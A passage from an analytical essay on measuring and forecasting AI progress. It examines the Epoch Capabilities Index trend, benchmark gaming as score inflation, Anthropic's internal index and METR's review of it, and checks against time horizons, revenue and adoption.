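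Fable 5.2 was therefore about five months ahead of the trend. Some of that lead may be due to Epoch AI's change of method in November, because Astra's score has risen to 169. GPT-4's score has fallen to 122, according to Globaia, which makes charts from public data on AI. That revision alone raises average growth between GPT-4 and GPT-5 from 10 points a year to almost 12.

The trend also depends on the starting date. Starting the line at GPT-5 Pro, in October 2025, gives 18 points a year instead of 14, partly because GPT-5 Pro beat GPT-5 by only 0.3 points and so makes a low starting point. With seven models in the fit, a forecaster can choose a faster or slower trend by moving the start a few months.

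Using only record holders also biases the level upwards, as reporting the best of several runs does. If three equally capable models have independent errors with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest estimate will be 1.7 points too high on average. With ten such models, it will be 3.1 points too high. Having more leading developers could therefore raise the record by about a point without any progress. This is small compared with a yearly rise of 14 points.

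### How solid is the break of April 2024?

According to Epoch AI, the ECI grew by about 8 points per year until April 2024 and about 15 per year afterwards. Epoch AI considers this consistent with METR's time horizons, where it found a 40% acceleration in October 2024. The agreement is loose, since the ECI's acceleration was about 90% and came six months earlier. Both measures could also have sped up because their tasks changed.

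The slope before the break is the weaker of the two estimates. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that GPT-4 led the index for about a year and that the lead has since changed hands 17 times, with each leader staying on top for a median of about seven weeks. In the September 2026 data, the record rose by only 1.4 points in the 13 months between GPT-4 and the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo. A slope of 8 must therefore come mostly from the rise up to GPT-4, where the data are sparse. GPT-4's 90% interval ran from 120.8 to 130.1.

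A stricter test is how well a curve predicts models that weren't used to fit it. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. It fitted each curve to earlier data and judged it mainly by its errors over the following six months.

The report applied this test to four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizons, an index of mathematics benchmarks and an index based on WeirdML. Two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, best described the first three. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several smoothly accelerating curves predicted almost as well, so the growth rate remains uncertain. This matters little for a six-month forecast, but a straight line and an exponential curve can be far apart after three years.

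WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers have not trained models for these conditions. The other three measures mostly cover mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers automatically and developers have deliberately tried to improve performance. The acceleration may therefore be real but narrower than the name "capabilities index" implies. However, WeirdML is weak evidence against a general speed-up because it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

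Some critics accept the acceleration but doubt that it will last. Developers had been spending very little on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts, so they could increase that spending quickly. Its growth must slow once it takes up much of a developer's computing budget. On this view, 15 points a year is a temporary rate.

### The Rosetta forecast

Ho and colleagues found that the best models gained 0.55 units a year, which is equivalent to about 13 ECI points. The 95% interval is 0.45 to 0.67 units, or 11 to 16 points. Extending the line gave a capability of about 4.4 in October 2028, or roughly 192 on the ECI.

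One year into the three-year forecast, the records are ahead of it. The forecast line passes through about 167 in November 2026, seven points below Fable 5.2. Uncertainty about the slope adds only about three points either way after a year, but that three-point range excludes the scatter of individual models and later revisions of the scale. Ho and colleagues call the forecast naive because it ignores the causes of progress. They say slower growth in computing power could slow progress, and AI systems could speed it up by helping with research.

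They also tested how quickly their method would detect an acceleration. They simulated models whose rate of improvement suddenly increased and benchmarks that became harder at a steady rate, then generated the models' scores on those benchmarks. They estimated capability from the scores alone and looked for a bend in the estimates over time. With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling in the rate of improvement within two to three months if all models sped up. Raising the noise from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long.

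This speed is less impressive given the method's false-alarm rate, which averaged 38% and ranged from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. If a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that progress has just doubled, an alarm should raise that probability only to about 40%, even if the method never misses a real doubling. At the recent pace, three months also bring only about two new records.

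### Constant and growing inflation

Let the index at time $t$ be $I(t)=A(t)+g(t)$, where $A$ is ability on the index's scale and $g$ is the inflation due to gaming. The slope of the index is then

$$\frac{dI}{dt}=\frac{dA}{dt}+\frac{dg}{dt}$$

If every new model's score is 5 points too high, the second term is zero, and the slope is right even though the level is wrong. If inflation instead grows by 2 points a year, it accounts for 2 of the 15 points in Epoch AI's yearly rise, and a three-year forecast will overstate the gain in ability by 6 points.

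A change in how fast gaming grows can look like a change in the pace of progress. The next table shows the real pace that would produce the increase in the ECI's growth from 8 to 15 points a year under different assumptions.

| Inflation due to gaming | Real growth before April 2024 | Real growth afterwards | Real speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 8 | 15 | 1.9 times |
| Grows by 2 points a year throughout | 6 | 13 | 2.2 times |
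| Starts growing by 2 points a year in April 2024 | 8 | 13 | 1.6 times |
| Starts growing by 7 points a year in April 2024 | 8 | 8 | none |

Steadily growing inflation makes the speed-up look smaller than it was. Gaming would have had to add more than 17 ECI points by late 2026 to create the whole break. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, that would raise a model's score from 50% to about 85%. The gaps between scores on public and private questions on MCP-Atlas averaged 4 to 8 percentage points, depending on the developer, which would correspond to only 1.5 to 3.4 ECI points on such a benchmark. Exposure to public questions is thus unlikely to explain the break. Training on tasks that resemble the tests could explain more of it, and would not show up in these gaps.

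Forecasters could estimate $dg/dt$ by running each year's best models on public questions and matched private ones. For scores near 50% on the same benchmark, a gap between public and private scores that widened by 5 percentage points a year would mean 2 ECI points a year of inflation. Extending the index's trend assumes that this inflation will keep growing, although the growth could stop when the benchmarks saturate or reverse when Epoch AI adds new ones.

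### Anthropic's version of the index

Anthropic computes its own version of the ECI to check whether its progress is accelerating, and uses it in the system cards it publishes with new models. The reference page *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes the data as about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, combined with Epoch AI's public scores. Anthropic fits two lines to the results and divides the later slope by the earlier one. Its safety policy treats a doubling of the pace as a "dramatic acceleration".

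Anthropic's index values can't be compared with Epoch AI's because few scores connect the internal benchmarks to the public ones. This leaves both the position and the spacing of the scale uncertain, so ten points on one index need not equal ten on the other. The two sets of benchmarks also measure different mixes of skills. Ratios of slopes are easier to compare, though they still depend on which tasks each index includes.

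Estimates of changes in growth also depend on single models. In the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the growth rate rose 1.86-fold if the break came at Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.28-fold if it came one model later, at Opus 4.6. With the later break, the new slope depended almost entirely on Mythos Preview, which was 5.8 points above the earlier trend. Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days later, was only 1.0 point above it.

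METR studied Anthropic's data from August to October 2026. It found that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Globaia reports growth of about 15 points a year before October 2025 and 29 since. An earlier system card, for Claude Haiku 5.5, reported a ratio of about 1.7. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, attributes the increase to newer internal models. He concedes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace.

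A single jump can produce much of such a result. Suppose scores follow the old trend except for a permanent six-point jump halfway through a year of evenly spaced releases. A line fitted to that year alone will be nine points a year too steep. If the line has to meet the earlier trend at the start of the year, it will be about seven points a year too steep, which is roughly half of the difference between 15 and 29. A steeper trend or further jumps would have to supply the rest.

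Globaia reports that on 10 November the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, put METR's result into its own model. In that model, 2027 brings about two years of progress at the old rate if the current pace holds, and four to five years if each gain speeds up the next. METR's data can't yet distinguish the two cases.

Gaming could distort the comparison in either direction. When METR added other developers' models, the ratio fell to 1.4. One explanation is that Anthropic was behind its competitors in 2025, so part of its later growth was catching up. The other is that competitors had tuned their earlier models more closely to these benchmarks, which would make the old trend look too high and hide some of the acceleration. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also cautioned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that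 growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

Outsiders can't settle these questions because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details would help other developers go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

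### Predicting time horizons

METR's time horizons offer a check against something closer to useful work. Ho and colleagues fitted a line from the index's capability scores to the logarithm of the time horizon, using about 60% of the models that had both, then tested it on the others. The index explained 85% of the variance ($R^2=0.85$). Only 18 of the 38 single benchmarks shared enough models with METR's data for the same test, and their median $R^2$ was 0.62. GPQA Diamond reached 0.75, while SWE-bench Verified predicted worse than guessing the average.

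The samples were small. Six single benchmarks did better than the index, including FrontierMath at 0.97, but each had at most 13 models, about half as many as the index. The test of the index probably used about ten models. With ten models, a squared correlation of 0.85 has a 95% interval from roughly 0.5 to 0.96.

A more serious problem is that capability and time horizons both rise with release date, so date alone would predict time horizons well. Ho and colleagues also split the models at random instead of by date. The index adds information beyond release date only if it can predict which of two models from the same month has the longer time horizon.

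Models newer than the published formula allow a rough test of its predictions. For Claude Opus 4.6 (ECI 155.0), the formula predicts a time horizon of about 6.5 hours, and METR estimated about 12 hours. For GPT-5.6 Sol (ECI 161.1), it predicts about 17 hours, and METR estimated 11.3 hours under its standard rule for cheating. The first prediction was too low and the second too high, each by less than a factor of two. Time horizons currently double about every four months, so each error amounts to less than about four months of progress.

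Longer forecasts magnify such errors, since an extra 0.1 units of capability raises the predicted time horizon by 45%. Ho and colleagues forecast a time horizon of 17 weeks for October 2028, with an interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. But putting their forecast capability of 4.4 into the formula gives about 1,900 hours, which is 48 working weeks of 40 hours or 11 weeks of continuous time. The relationship between capability and time horizon can also change. Epoch AI says that 5 ECI points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon when it launched the index, but doesn't promise that this will always hold.

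Even a perfect match would not rule out gaming. Time horizons are also test scores, mostly on automatically scored software tasks, so training aimed at such tasks could raise both the horizons and the index.

### Revenue, adoption and developers' output

Revenue is harder to inflate by training on test questions, because customers pay for what a model does for them. The AI Futures Project associates a rise of 15 ECI points with a tenfold rise in revenue. The table compares this rule with the revenue growth that Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports for leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini. The ECI gains are changes in the record score in Epoch AI's September 2026 data.

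| Period | Gain in record ECI | Revenue growth under the rule | Actual revenue growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 16.5 | 12.6 times | 3.2 times |
| 2025 | 12.4 | 6.7 times | 4.7 times |
| Early 2026, yearly rate | about 15 | about 10 times | 8 times |

The rule fits 2026 fairly well and 2024 badly. Revenue grew least in the year when the index rose most, perhaps because customers take time to adopt new models. Three periods are too few to distinguish a one-year delay from no relationship.

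Total revenue growth can also speed up even if no single company's growth does. Todd puts OpenAI's growth at three to four times a year and Anthropic's at ten times. Suppose Anthropic starts with a tenth of the combined revenue and the companies keep growing 3.5-fold and tenfold a year. Their total will grow 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, because the faster-growing company makes up more of it each year. Strong revenue growth would confirm that customers find the models more useful, but not that ability is rising by 15 points a year. If the index kept climbing for several years while revenue stalled and prices stayed stable, there would be good reason to doubt the index.

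Adoption rises more slowly than test scores. Globaia, using Stanford's 2026 AI Index, reports that the best scores on four tests of AI agents rose from 1–20% in 2024 to 66–93%. Yet the share of organisations using agents remained in single digits for most business functions. The tests may exaggerate what agents can do at work, or firms may need time to change their software and procedures, in which case low adoption would be weak evidence against the index. Wide adoption would be better evidence that models are useful, although lower prices could cause it without any gain in ability.

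Developers' output is closer to the ability that coding benchmarks claim to measure, but progress does not speed up in proportion to the amount of code. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, analysed what Anthropic's figures on code output imply for the speed of its research. Suppose work other than coding takes half an engineer's time and no tool can speed it up. Even if coding took no time, she could finish only twice as many projects. If she writes eight times as much code, either the other work has become faster too or much of the extra code adds little. Kwa notes that some colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

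Self-reports are even weaker evidence. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, while METR estimated that the company's overall progress was about twice as fast as before. Infobae reports that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because staff put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

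Comparing models on sale at the same time would avoid the problem that everything rises together over time. If the index measures useful ability, customers choosing between two models at the same price should more often keep using the higher-scoring one, and developers should need to make fewer corrections to its code. Marketing and habit would still influence customers' choices, so a trial that randomly assigned models to users, without showing the models' names, would be more convincing than sales figures.
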